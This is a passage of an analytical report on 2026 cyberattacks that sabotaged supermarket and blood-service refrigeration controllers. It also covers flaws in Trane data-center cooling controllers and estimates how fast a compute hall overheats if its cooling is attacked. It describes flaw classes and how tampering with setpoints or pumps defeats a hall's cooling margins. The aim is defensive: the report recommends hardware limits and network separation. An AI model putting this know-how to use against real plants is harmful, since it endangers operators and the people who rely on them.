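| November 9 | CERT-FR | About 700 retail sites, plus butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories |

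The chain-by-chain figures add up to only about 500. The other 200 or so may belong to Leclerc, the wholesaler Metro or other brands of the Casino group, all of which CERT-FR lists among the victims. The figure of 350 still appeared in reports at the end of October, when it was already out of date.

Nobody has published an official total for the losses. On the first day an Intermarché spokesperson spoke of "at least thousands of euros", while the company's chief executive, Thierry Cotillard, later estimated tens of millions nationwide. Two supermarkets in Haguenau, in Alsace, lost €270,000 of goods between them. If all 700 sites had lost as much on average, the total would be about €95 million. Stores that make the news have usually lost more than most, so the real total is probably lower, but Cotillard's estimate, which works out to roughly €30,000 or more per site, is plausible.

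The French agencies count at least 15 fires and the prosecutor about 20, so the two figures are compatible.

The reported temperatures of 50°C, 110°C and 150°C are mostly settings, not measured temperatures. A cold room can get nowhere near 150°C, and a defrost temperature is a limit for the heater, not a target for the room. The 50°C in Gradignan is different because the manager described it as the temperature of the room. Some press reports confuse settings with room temperatures. For example, Infosecurity Magazine described French blood banks' cold rooms as having been "turned to a boiling temperature of 110°C", although the blood service saved its stock, which would have been impossible at that heat.

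### Were the published flaws to blame?

Danfoss responded on October 12 that many of the affected units were too old to receive updates or had outdated firmware, The Korea Times reported. The company added that it had long advised customers to update supported systems and replace old ones. Several experts made similar points. Ken Munro of Pen Test Partners, a British security testing company, told Reuters that the well-known flaws had made the attacks easy.

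The head of ANSSI, Vincent Strubel, disagreed that the attackers had used the flaws published by researchers. He told a French Senate committee on October 21 that they had exploited basic security failings, such as equipment connected directly to the internet, unprotected administration pages and weak passwords, according to Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*.

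Strubel's account is more convincing because ANSSI had investigated the compromised controllers and the outside experts had not. It also explains why the attack affected both Danfoss and Copeland equipment, which have different flaws but can have the same weak passwords. Still, nobody has published logs from a French store, and the French agencies' later report does not describe how the attackers logged in.

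Danfoss's response is therefore accurate but incomplete. New firmware would not have protected a store with a weak password, and it did not fix every software flaw. On November 20 Danfoss confirmed another flaw in the AK-SM 800A series, which an attacker could exploit without logging in. CISA rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. No patch was available, and Danfoss planned to fix the flaw in a later version, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*. In the meantime it told customers to keep the controllers off the internet and turn on a stricter security mode, which it would later make mandatory. No report connects this flaw with the attacks.

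Owners who rely on patches have less time to install them than they used to. On October 13 Claroty published a test in which an AI coding agent reproduced the older Danfoss flaws in about 28 minutes for roughly $6. The agent analyzed the login flaw incorrectly until the researchers gave it more tools and guidance. The test does not show that the French attackers used AI.

### The second wave

On the night of November 1, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration systems in several countries at once. The reported number of countries rose from seven to nine, then 11 and 12. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* lists Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, Finland, Ireland, Estonia and the Netherlands, and Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* adds Denmark. Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes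 Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) also includes victims in Britain and France in the count of 11. The number probably rose because more victims came forward and some counts leave out France.

The most detailed public record of an intrusion comes from this night. Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about attacks, analyzed the event log of an XWEB Pro controller at an unnamed refrigeration site. Two users logged in as the administrator from addresses in Australia and the Netherlands. They read the settings of 31 devices and made 743 changes, including setpoints of 110°C and 150°C. They also sent commands to mute the alarms and lock the keypads, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic*.

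The controller still had its factory login, so the attackers did not need a software flaw. This supports Strubel's explanation, though the evidence comes from one site in a different wave. If the keypad commands worked, staff could not have corrected the temperatures at the equipment and would have had to cut its power. The log cannot show how warm the equipment became or whether any food spoiled.

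Warnings helped at least in Estonia, where the information security authority had alerted supermarkets after the French attack. When attackers set the refrigeration at a Selver store to 50°C on November 2, the company that serviced it reacted quickly and prevented significant damage, a spokesperson for the authority told NPR.

### How the French blood service saved its stock

That same night, attackers raised the temperature and defrost settings in cold rooms at three sites of the Établissement français du sang (EFS), France's national blood service. The EFS said the attackers got in through a supplier of its refrigeration equipment. The weekly Le Canard Enchaîné named the supplier as Coolworld, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers*.

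The intruders used much the same method as in the supermarkets, but here monitoring alarms alerted the staff, who rescued the blood. The alarms probably ran on equipment separate from the controllers, because otherwise the attackers could have turned them off, as they had in France three weeks earlier. The published accounts are unclear on this point.

The alarm also had to reach someone who could act on it. A blood service has night staff and somewhere else to keep its stock. A supermarket usually has neither at 11 p.m. on a Sunday, so even a working alarm might have saved only part of the food in Gradignan.

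### Who did it?

On November 9 France accused Iran of the October attack. The C4, a group that includes ANSSI, the armed forces' cyber command and France's foreign and domestic intelligence services, named a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called Shahid Kaveh as the attacker. US agencies had already identified that unit with CyberAv3ngers, a group known for taking over exposed industrial controllers. France summoned the Iranian ambassador, and the Paris prosecutor sought arrest warrants for three of the officials in charge. Iran denies the accusation.

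The C4 published four clues. The attackers' servers had also scanned Schneider Electric industrial equipment, using methods that the unit had used since at least April. The attackers found their targets with the unit's usual search engine for connected devices. CyberbanNews, a website that the C4 describes as the unit's mouthpiece, publicized the attack on October 13. Investigators found traces of Persian on the attackers' servers.

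None of these clues is conclusive. Anyone can use the search engine, most of the world's press was covering the attack by October 13, and an attacker can plant traces of a language. The servers are the best evidence, but the C4 ties them to Shahid Kaveh through scanning methods that other groups could copy. Diario TI also cites Iranian internet addresses, but such addresses appear in the C4's report only in the account of a separate attack in 2024.

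The accusation is also more persuasive because small hydroelectric plants in France with Schneider Electric equipment suffered moderate effects at the same time, and because the unit had claimed an attack on Israeli refrigeration equipment that spring. The intelligence services probably also have unpublished evidence. Iran is therefore the most likely culprit for the October attacks, though the public evidence alone is not conclusive.

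Munro had suggested on October 13 that the culprits could be "kids messing around", since a government would have no reason to attack only some of France's fridges. The second wave weakens that argument only if the same people carried out both waves.

The C4's report does not cover the November attacks, and Infosecurity Magazine went too far when it linked both waves to Iranian state actors. On November 4 two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed the European attacks and published what they described as stolen logins for Danfoss and Copeland equipment. Such groups have attacked refrigeration before, but they also claim attacks they did not carry out. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne told NPR that Russian involvement was credible but that evidence linking the groups to these incidents was missing. He said investigators would need records such as access logs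 and configuration changes.

Published logins prove little when controllers still use the factory defaults, because anyone could have compiled a list of them. The similar settings in the two waves are also weak evidence of a common author, because someone else could have copied the October attackers. By November the press had reported which equipment they had taken over and what they had done to it. Ransom-ISAC found nothing to connect its case with the French attacks or with the pro-Russian groups.

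### Advice from governments

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre published an advisory on November 3, and the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, issued a joint statement the next day. The Irish centre told organizations to check all remotely accessible refrigeration equipment, whatever its make, for unauthorized changes to temperatures, defrost schedules, alarms and access rights, MeriTalk reported.

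On November 5, five US agencies, including CISA and the FBI, warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration systems worldwide and could cause a loss of view. They told owners to take controllers off the internet, put them on a separate network, change default passwords and let only approved devices make changes. Food Processing's *Feds Warn U.S. Grocers About Refrigeration Cyberattacks in Europe* reproduces much of the warning.

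The last item on the US list was to limit the setpoints that the equipment below the supervisory controller will accept. If the French freezers had rejected absurd values, the attackers could have done much less harm, however they logged in. Limits would not stop a smaller change, such as raising a freezer from −22°C to −10°C. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, which shares security information among health organizations, recommended safeguards that software cannot override, such as mechanical cut-offs and independent temperature alarms. A cut-off that disconnects an overheating defrost heater would probably have prevented some of the fires.

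CERT-FR told owners to reset a compromised controller to its factory state and reconfigure it. It later warned that a reset alone could leave the equipment vulnerable, according to MeNow's *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés* (2026). A reset removes the intruder's changes but leaves the controller on the internet, possibly with its factory password restored. CERT-FR and the Irish agency both regard limiting connections to the contractor's addresses as a temporary measure. This restriction fails if an intruder takes over the contractor's computer.

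### Fewer controllers on the internet

On November 5 Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, reported that the number of exposed Danfoss and Copeland refrigeration controllers had fallen by 53%. Censys thought owners or internet providers had disconnected them. An Infosecurity Magazine headline put the drop for Danfoss controllers in France at 71%. Owners acted faster than they had after earlier warnings about KNX, presumably because they had seen pictures of supermarkets throwing away food.

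47% of the controllers were still exposed after the best-publicized attack of its kind. The percentages are more informative than the counts, which depend on the search engine and the models it includes. Claroty counted 2,765 Danfoss devices with Censys, and on October 13 Reuters found at least 4,500 with Shodan, more than the August search had found.

Criminals can also use an exposed controller without touching the temperature. SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, found some XWEB controllers sending spam and others relaying strangers' internet traffic. One in Trinidad and Tobago connected to 10,643 other computers in 17 hours. The company had only low to medium confidence in its overall findings and did not link them to the European attacks. As in the Lappeenranta heating failure, people with no interest in a building may still have a use for its equipment.

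Britain narrowly avoided similar attacks, according to Pen Test Partners. Its supermarkets mostly use controllers from another manufacturer, Resource Data Management (RDM). Neil McCourt of Omega Solutions, a refrigeration data company, found a serious flaw in these controllers in late October, and Pen Test Partners confirmed it. Retailers, government agencies and RDM then spent about three weeks secretly taking thousands of controllers off the internet, some by hand, before news of the flaw could spread. RDM released new firmware but told the BBC that the comparison with the French attacks was unfair, because an attacker would first have needed to obtain a piece of its hardware.

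The operation did not reach everyone, and smaller companies may still be exposed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also knew of a few organizations that the attacks may already have affected, according to *UK finds fix for fridge and freezer vulnerability after European hacks* (2026).

In France, ANSSI had advised against connecting industrial systems directly to the internet since 2014, but it cannot require supermarkets to comply. Store owners, refrigeration contractors and manufacturers often do not know who should secure the equipment or who should pay, according to Alliancy's *Le CISO OT d’EDF plaide pour des exercices de résilience cyber*. On November 17, French deputies passed a bill to apply the EU's NIS 2 directive, which imposes security rules on nearly 20,000 organizations in France. The Senate plans an inquiry into cyberattacks, with a report due in April or May 2027,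 according to Clubic's *Le Sénat va lancer une commission d’enquête sur les cyberattaques*.

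## Flaws found in a data center cooling controller in 2026

In June 2026, Claroty published five flaws in a controller that data centers use for cooling. The company had also studied the Danfoss and Copeland refrigeration controllers. No published account of the refrigeration attacks that autumn mentions a data center.

The Tracer SC+ is a supervisory controller made by Trane, a manufacturer of heating and cooling equipment. In a September 2025 press release, *Trane Expands Its Digital Ecosystem To Enhance Data Center Energy Efficiency*, Trane Technologies announced a data center version of its chiller plant program, citing the demands of AI. The program decides which chillers run and in what order, as the plant controller did in the hot-afternoon example.

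Claroty told Trane and CISA about the flaws before it told the public. Trane released new firmware on March 1, 2026, and CISA published *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (2026) on March 12. Owners had about three months to update before Claroty explained how the flaws worked. Trane lists all five on its website, so nobody disputes that they exist. But the technical account comes only from Claroty, which sells protection for this kind of equipment, and the account describes no test on a working chiller plant.

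| Class of flaw | What an intruder gains | Severity (0 to 10) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login response computed without a secret | Complete control of the controller, if its remote service is on | 8.1 | New firmware |
| Crash before login | The power to stop the controller's main program | 7.5 | New firmware |
| Credentials identical in every device | Logins for Trane's remote services | 6.8 | Changes to Trane's cloud service |
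| Web functions without a login | Details of the controller, the building and the connected devices | 5.8 | New firmware |
| Encryption keys identical in every device | The ability to read protected settings and backups | 5.8 | Unspecified controls that Trane described to customers |

### A challenge with no secret

Trane's technicians can log in to a Tracer SC+ from a distance to diagnose faults. When somebody connects, the controller sends a random code, called the challenge, and admits the caller only if the correct response comes back. This is a common way to check identity without sending a password over the network, and it works as long as the response depends on something that only a genuine technician has:

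response = f(challenge, secret)

Since the challenge changes every time, an eavesdropper who records one login cannot use the recording for another. But Claroty found that the Tracer SC+ computed the correct response from the challenge alone:

response = f(challenge)

Anyone who knows the rule can answer any challenge. If a sentry calls out a number and admits whoever replies with its double, calling out a new number each time does not help once people know about the doubling. Trane's rule was more complicated, but that only made it slower to work out. Each controller also has to contain the rule to check the response, so anyone who obtains the software can study it. Schneier made the same point in 2012 when he wrote that the Niagara backdoor was protected only by secrecy.

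A successful caller gets root access to the controller. The connection is encrypted, which mostly helps the intruder here, because it hides what they type from anyone watching the network.

Claroty recommended using a key pair instead. Each controller would hold a public key, which can verify a response but not produce one, and Trane would keep the private key needed to create valid responses. Someone who took a controller apart would then find nothing they could use to get into another.

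### Web functions that ask for no login

Several functions on the Tracer SC+ did not check whether a request came from a logged-in user. Anyone who could reach the web server could request the controller's serial number, its cloud settings, a report on the BACnet devices connected to it, and floor plans and pictures from the operators' screens.

This saves an intruder some of the groundwork the attackers in Lviv had to do, but the intruder would still need more than a list of the building's devices.

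Claroty also wrote that an outsider could use these functions to communicate with the devices below the controller. If that includes sending commands, this flaw may be the worst of the five, because it does not depend on the remote service and basic BACnet devices would carry out the commands. The evidence for this is thin, since all of Claroty's published examples involve reading information, and CISA's severity score reflects a limited loss of information and no ability to change anything. Facilities Dive repeated the stronger claim without this qualification.

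### The same keys in every controller

Claroty found that the controller stored a file with logins for several of Trane's remote services. The file was encrypted, but its decryption key was also on the controller, and both were the same in every unit. Some of the logins relied on values that an outsider could guess or look up.

A shared login does not identify the device or person using it, so Trane's servers would have received the same credentials from a genuine controller as from someone who had copied them out of a second-hand one. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-28255* (2026), a copy of the public record, an intruder needs a high level of access to a device to exploit this flaw. That requirement is a real obstacle on somebody else's controller, but it matters less to someone who has bought one.

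The other shared keys protect stored settings, backups and firmware updates. In the German KNX building, a key from one badly protected device unlocked the others, which helped the owner. With the Tracer SC+, a key from one device would help an intruder in the same way, and it would work on every customer's devices, not just those in one building.

Owners could not fix these two flaws by updating. Trane addressed the shared logins with what CISA's advisory calls "enhanced cloud security controls" and told customers directly about its measures for the keys. A fix on Trane's side makes sense for the logins, since they give access to Trane's own servers, but outsiders cannot judge how well either measure works.

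### A crash before the login

One program on the Tracer SC+ handles both its web pages and its BACnet connections. The program did not limit the length of one part of an incoming web request, so an oversized request could use up the memory and crash it. A password cannot prevent this, because the program must read a request before it can check who sent it. The controllers in Lappeenranta had a related problem.

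When the program crashed, staff would probably lose their view of the plant, and other BACnet devices would lose contact with the controller. Claroty does not describe what happens to the chillers or whether the program restarts by itself. With the field controllers still working, a single crash might do little harm on a mild day. An attacker who crashed the program repeatedly while the cooling load was rising could keep the controller from starting another chiller.

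CISA marked this flaw and the missing logins, but not the flaw in the remote service, as ones an attacker could exploit automatically in many places at once.

### Which controllers are at risk?

The most severe flaw can be exploited only if someone has turned on the remote service, which is off by default. MITRE's *Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm vulnerability* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalog, therefore rates the attack as complex and dependent on conditions at the site. It still scores the flaw 9.2 on a newer version of the severity scale, because an attacker who meets those conditions gains full control of the controller.

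Trane also advises owners to keep these controllers off the public internet. An outside attacker cannot use the flaws on a site that follows this advice and has left the service off. If the controller is exposed but the service is off, the attacker can map the building and crash the program. Complete control "from the outside", as Claroty put it, requires the controller to be exposed and the service to be turned on. Claroty does not say how many sites meet either condition or how many data centers use the Tracer SC+.

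Leaving the service off by default is a limited safeguard, because a technician may turn it on to solve a problem and forget to turn it off. Many KNX gateways stayed open this way. An owner can check the setting in a few minutes.

The flaws also matter when an intruder is already on the company's network. If the BACnet field controllers are on a separate network and the Tracer SC+ supervisory controller connects to both, the intruder can reach them through it. Trane's advice in an earlier CISA advisory, *Trane Tracer*, also covers this case, since it tells owners to use VLANs to separate Tracer controls from other devices.

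Claroty's article gives two different limits for the affected software, 5.20 and 6.2, while CISA lists every version of the Tracer SC+ before 6.3.2310. It is safest to assume that anything older than 6.3 needs the update. CISA also lists releases of the older Tracer SC before 4.4 SP7. Trane stopped supporting that model at the end of 2022 and recommended replacing it, but some are probably still running because owners keep building controllers for a long time.

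Two of these classes of flaw had appeared in Trane products before. Trane Technologies' public list, *Product Security*, includes an information leak in the Tracer SC from 2016 and built-in credentials in another product from 2017. According to the same page, an outside auditor has validated Trane's process for developing secure software. That validation may be more informative about Trane's new code than about code that customers installed years ago.

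### Has anyone exploited the flaws?

There is no public report of the flaws being exploited as of early December 2026. CISA knew of no exploitation when it published its advisory, and the catalog entry for the worst flaw, last updated on March 13, lists exploitation as "none". In late November, Trane's list still gave March 12 as the date of its last change. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) describes a warning that five US agencies issued on November 5 about refrigeration and cold-chain equipment.

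The official records are less reassuring than they look because they do not cover the period after Claroty published the details, when an attack became easier. CISA made these assessments three months before publication, and nobody appears to have revised them since.

This can change within months, as the Copeland refrigeration controllers show. CISA's February 2026 advisory on them recorded no exploitation either. By November, Help Net Security reported, SecurityScorecard believed that criminals sending spam through those controllers had most likely got in through one of the listed flaws, which bypassed the login check. SecurityScorecard was not very confident of this, and Copeland's controllers were a better-known target by then.

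Along with the Trane research, Claroty announced two flaws in network cards that connect Vertiv's backup power units to a data center's network. Both scored 9.8, and an attacker could use them to switch off the equipment that a unit powers. Vertiv has released updates. Neither Trane nor Vertiv responded to Facilities Dive's request for comment.

### Claroty's survey of data centers

On July 29, 2026, Claroty (2026) announced a survey of more than 750,000 devices in "the world's biggest data center facilities". Claroty classed 174,577 of them as data center infrastructure, which includes building management, cooling, power and fire protection equipment. The rest were office and server computers, other control systems and small connected devices such as sensors.

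Claroty did not say how it chose the facilities, how many there were, who ran them, where they were or when it collected the data. A year earlier, it had reported that a survey of building management systems covered 467,000 systems in 529 organizations. The new sample most likely came from its customers' networks, since Claroty (2026) advertises a store of data from more than 20,000 sites that run its product. Customers who pay for monitoring may be more careful than other operators, or they may have bought it because their networks were in poor shape. Either way, the percentages describe Claroty's sample and not data centers in general.

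Claroty's full *State of CPS Security* report (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems) found that 88% of the building management systems it covered communicated over insecure protocols. The most common was BACnet, which 42% used. Systems using insecure protocols would probably obey an outsider who reached them, but the 88% figure doesn't measure how many outsiders could.

The survey also found that 40% had outdated firmware. Claroty does not define "outdated", and a controller can be one release behind without having a serious flaw. Only 800, about 1%, had a flaw that attackers are known to have exploited. This probably understates the danger, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has yet been caught using. A Tracer SC+ without the March update would not count towards the 1%, although it should count towards the 40%.

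The 88% and 40% figures come from a table of 66,395 building management systems, but another table in the same report has 39,335. Claroty doesn't explain the difference. It groups these systems with OT on one page and with infrastructure on another, so the larger count may combine both groups.

### What "one hop away" means

Claroty found that 993 of the 174,577 devices were directly exposed to the internet. Claroty gives this as 0.4%, but the figure is nearly 0.6%. The company's main warning concerns another 32,157, or 18%, that were "one hop away", meaning that they communicate with a system that has a risky connection to the internet. For example, a chiller controller might send its readings to a server that passes them on to a cloud service.

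| Type of device | Total | Directly exposed | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building management systems | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (14%) |
| Cooling and ventilation | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (33%) |
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41%) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (19%) |
| All infrastructure, including other types | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 (18%) |

An attacker would have to take over the second system first, and how hard that is depends on whether outsiders can contact it directly. They can if it is "internet-exposed", as Claroty describes it in some passages. In others, Claroty says only that it makes "risky outbound connections", in which case an outsider would need another way in, such as a malicious update or a stolen login. Claroty does not define "risky" or report how many of the 32,157 devices fall into each group.

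The second system must then be able to send commands to the device. A basic BACnet or Modbus device would usually accept write requests even from a server that only collects temperatures. A gateway that blocks write requests would prevent this, but the survey did not report how many sites had one. So "one hop away" identifies connections that an owner should check, but it doesn't show that an attacker could use them.

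The press release overstated the finding by describing nearly one in five "assets" as one hop away in a sentence about all 750,000 devices. The full report gives the 18% figure only for the infrastructure group.

### What the survey cannot show about AI data centers

Claroty introduced the survey by discussing the growth of AI, and mentioned five gigawatt-scale campuses due to open in the United States in 2026. But it did not separate sites that run AI from those that host websites or bank records, or new buildings from old ones, so the sample may include many dense AI halls or none.

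A new AI data center could be more or less secure than the averages suggest. Its controllers should have recent firmware, and its owner could have specified BACnet/SC from the start. But it may also have been built in a hurry, with more contractors on the network and more equipment reporting to its manufacturers' cloud services.

The categories are also a poor fit. The report has no separate figures for liquid cooling, which many dense AI racks need, and cooling and ventilation devices make up only about 2% of the infrastructure sample. It counts devices rather than halls, so a humidity sensor and a controller for a whole chiller plant each count as one. A site whose only device one hop away is the plant controller could therefore be less safe than a site with a thousand devices at that distance.

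The survey also contains no evidence of an attack on cooling. The only incident it describes is an April 2026 claim by Killnet, a pro-Russian group, that it had reached 120,000 backup power units after attacking a French data center and a power equipment supplier. Claroty calls this a significant breach, but its source is another security company's account of what the attackers said and showed. That is not enough to establish what they controlled, as was also true of the groups that claimed November's refrigeration attacks.

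## What such intrusions could do to the cooling of a compute hall

A compute hall turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so an intruder could overheat it within minutes by stopping the cooling, whereas the supermarket attackers needed defrost heaters. The harm an intruder could do therefore depends on which machines keep cooling when the building's network sends them bad commands or none.

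### How the cooling works

In an air-cooled hall, air handlers blow air over coils filled with chilled water and through the servers, then draw the hot air back. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant distribution units pump liquid through a closed loop that runs past the chips, and a heat exchanger in each unit passes the heat to the building's water. Both usually rely on a chiller plant like the one in the hot-afternoon example, although liquid cooling can work with warmer water and may need the chillers less.

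Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* that AI racks draw more than 50 kilowatts each, ten times as much as conventional ones. An AI chip can go from idle to full power in milliseconds, while chillers and pumps take minutes to hours to catch up. Operators therefore tend to set the cooling much colder than the servers need, as a margin against sudden heat.

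Most of the machines have their own controllers. The table shows a typical division of work, though details vary between sites.

| Equipment | What it can do alone | What it takes from the plant controller or BMS |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller | Hold its water at the last setpoint, and stop itself if it is in danger | Start and stop signals, water setpoint |
| Pumps and cooling towers | Keep running at the last speed | When to start and how fast to run |
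| Air handlers | Hold an air temperature with their own fan and valve | Air setpoint, sometimes fan speed |
| Coolant distribution units | Keep pumping and hold a coolant temperature | Coolant setpoint |

If the BMS simply stops communicating, a hall can stay cool for some time. Problems begin when the load rises and nothing starts the next chiller, or when a machine stops and nothing starts a backup.

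A chiller also has safety cut-outs, which stop it if, for example, the refrigerant pressure gets too high or the water comes close to freezing. They work without the network, so an intruder on the network cannot easily override them. But they protect the chiller, not the servers, and each time one trips, the hall has less cooling.

Chillers also stop for ordinary reasons. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (Zheng, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes compressors and cooling tower fans that draw power directly from the grid and disconnect when the voltage dips. The air handlers can switch to the backup batteries that supply the servers. ("Ride-through" in the title refers to electrical disturbances, not loss of cooling.) A well-designed hall must therefore already cope with a few minutes without chillers, and many keep a tank of cold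 water for this.

### When the control system failed in Tokyo

The best public evidence of how a data center behaves without its control system comes from an accident at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) site in Tokyo. In August 2019, a bug in third-party cooling control software overwhelmed the site's control system. The Stack (2026) retold AWS's account after a later failure.

AWS had planned for the cooling to run at maximum if the control system failed, until somebody repaired the system. At one data center, the cooling shut down instead. Staff then tried a "purge" mode, meant to blow the hot air out quickly, but that failed too. They had to check the equipment by hand and set each machine to maximum cooling, and found that the controllers for some air handlers had stopped responding and needed a reset.

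Servers began to shut down at 8:36 p.m. Pacific time, and the chillers came back at 11:21 p.m., according to the AWS notice in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*. The hall was without chillers for at least 2 hours and 45 minutes.

Local controllers can keep a hall cool on their own only if somebody has set them up to do so and tested it. The default of switching to maximum cooling also has a gap that matters more for an attack than for a bug. Equipment switches when the control system stops communicating, so an intruder who leaves the system running and sends false commands through it does not trigger the switch.

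### Why spare chillers may not help

Data centers usually have more cooling machines than they need. Suppose a hall needs four chillers and has five, and each has a 1% chance of being out of service at any moment. If the chillers fail independently, the chance that two or more are out together is about 0.1%. A sixth chiller lowers the chance of a shortage to about 0.002%.

Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that a faulty or hijacked controller has stopped all the chillers. The chance of a shortage is then about 0.2% with five chillers and 0.1% with six, and a seventh would change almost nothing. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any set of machines run by the same controller.

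Similar cooling failures have happened by accident. AWS wrote that the fault in Tokyo caused "multiple, redundant cooling systems" to fail. Petri reported that a control system failure disabled several air handlers at an AWS site in Frankfurt in June 2021. On May 7, 2026, several cooling units failed at once in an AWS hall in Virginia, which stopped nearly all trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading Outage* (2026). The Virginia failure may have had a different kind of cause. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* noted that Amazon had not explained it.

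The remedy is to divide the plant's controls as well as its machines. If two groups of chillers have separate controllers, networks and logins, an intruder has to break in twice. Each group must also be large enough to remove a useful share of the heat on its own. Much of the benefit would be lost if an integrator used a single support account for both groups.

### How many minutes

Thermal ride-through is the time servers can keep running after cooling stops. For a store of water, a simple estimate is

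time = volume × density × specific heat × usable warming ÷ heat load

A 10 MW hall with 200 cubic metres of chilled water, which can warm by 6°C before it is too warm to use, can absorb

200 m³ × 1,000 kg/m³ × 4,186 J/kg·°C × 6°C ≈ 5.0 GJ

At 10 MW this lasts about 500 seconds, or a little over 8 minutes.

The estimate assumes that the load is full and that the pumps and air handlers keep working. The pumps have to move about 400 litres a second to use the whole store in that time. If an intruder also stops the pumps, the cold water stays in the tank and doesn't cool the servers.

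An attack that removes only part of the cooling leaves longer, because the store has to cover only the shortfall:

| Cooling still running in the 10 MW hall | Time the store lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 8 minutes |
| 5 MW | 17 minutes |
| 8 MW | 42 minutes |

Liquid-cooled racks have much less time if the heat exchanger loses its cold water. Suppose a row uses 1 MW, which is about 20 racks at 50 kW, and its loop holds 1 cubic metre of a coolant similar to water. If the coolant can warm by 10°C, it can absorb about 42 MJ, which is 42 seconds of the row's heat. A larger loop would extend this time in proportion to its volume, and any cold water still in the building's pipes would also extend it. If the coolant pumps stop, the chips have even less time because the liquid beside them no longer moves.

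The room and the servers also store heat. Takci, Day and Qadrdan (2025), in *Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support*, modeled an air-cooled 1 MW hall. The heat capacities they used for the computing equipment, racks and aisle air add up to about 39 MJ per degree. Without cooling, such a hall would warm by a degree roughly every 39 seconds. It would go from 22.5°C, the model's upper limit for the aisle that feeds the servers, to 27°C in about three minutes. That is the top of the range ASHRAE recommends (18 to 27°C), not the temperature at which servers fail. The air reaching the servers would probably warm faster at first, since metal takes time to absorb heat.

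A hall full of AI racks may overheat sooner than this model predicts. The same megawatt fits into perhaps a tenth as many racks, so there is probably less metal to absorb the heat. AI servers are heavy, though, so the difference in metal may be less than tenfold.

How much a cold store would help in an emergency depends on how fast it can release cooling as well as how much it holds. The modeled hall's tank holds 1,000 kilowatt-hours of cooling, enough in principle for an hour at 1 MW, but it can release only 300 kilowatts. The other 700 kilowatts of heat would still warm the room by a degree every 56 seconds. That release rate suits the paper's purpose of shifting electricity use to cheaper hours, but it would be little help if the main cooling failed.

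Real failures have taken longer than these estimates to reach the servers. On December 18, 2022, the chillers failed at an Alibaba Cloud data center in Hong Kong. The first servers went offline at 9:23 a.m., 27 minutes after the first alert, according to a repost of Alibaba Cloud's *关于阿里云香港Region可用区C服务中断事件的说明* (roughly, "Statement on the service disruption in Zone C of the Hong Kong region"). The delay may have been longer because some cooling continued or the hall was not full. The company restored power to the last room only after 10:50 p.m., and some customers were without service for more than 24 hours (Qu, 2022, *Alibaba cloud services unit's review finds system breakdown a week ago*).

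With so little time, a technician who has to drive to the site will arrive too late, so the barriers have to work automatically or be operated by someone already there.

### Changed settings

An intruder could raise a setpoint or stop a machine. What a warmer setpoint does to the servers follows from the standard formula for a cooling coil, which Shen and colleagues use in their model:

supply air temperature = return air temperature − ε × (return air temperature − chilled water temperature)

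Here ε is the coil's effectiveness, a number between 0 and 1. If air enters the servers at 22°C and leaves at 34°C, and the chilled water is at 7°C, ε is about 0.44. If someone raises the water to 12°C, the coil at first supplies air at about 24°C. The servers then return warmer air to the coil, so the supply keeps warming until it settles at 27°C, having risen by the same 5°C as the water. This assumes that fan speed and water flow stay constant. Real air handlers would open their valves and speed up their fans, so the rise would be smaller as long as they had spare capacity.

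Raising the chiller's setpoint from 7 to 12°C, which an ordinary BACnet controller would accept, therefore leaves this hall at the top of ASHRAE's recommended range, and its servers keep running. Raising it to 20°C would bring the air to 35°C. If the chiller rejects any setpoint above 12°C, an intruder can use up the hall's safety margin but can't overheat it this way. In their November warning about refrigeration, the US agencies recommended such limits along with alerts for any deviation, Help Net Security reported. The agencies listed health care, food, chemicals and transportation as the sectors that rely on such systems, but not data centers.

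The limit on setpoints must be built into the equipment, where a command from the network cannot change it. However, such a limit restricts how far data centers can vary their cooling with the price of electricity, as Shen and colleagues and Takci and colleagues propose, because that requires a wider range of permitted setpoints and a smaller safety margin. Shen and colleagues' controller almost never let a simulated hall overheat, but they tested it against sudden workloads, not false commands.

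Limits on setpoints do not block a command to stop the cooling. To protect against that, the hall needs a thermostat wired directly to the cooling plant that starts the chillers and opens the valves when the room gets too hot, regardless of network commands. The thermostat should not override the chillers' own safety cut-outs, because replacing a damaged chiller can take much longer than restarting a server.

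In May 2026 attackers hit a large food plant in Israel, where an engineer smelled smoke and found broken compressors in the industrial freezers. *A new cold war* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that the plant stopped for over a week while it waited for parts from abroad. The account comes from Omri Segev Moyal, whose company Profero responded to the attack and who blamed Iranian military hackers. He did not explain how the compressors broke, so it is unclear whether their cut-outs failed, or whether they had any suitable ones. In *Preparing For Emerging Cybersecurity Attacks Against Chillers* (Kurt, 2024), Kaitlin Logan of Johnson Controls warned that an intruder could damage a chiller and other equipment, and perhaps bring the whole cooling system offline.

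### False or missing readings

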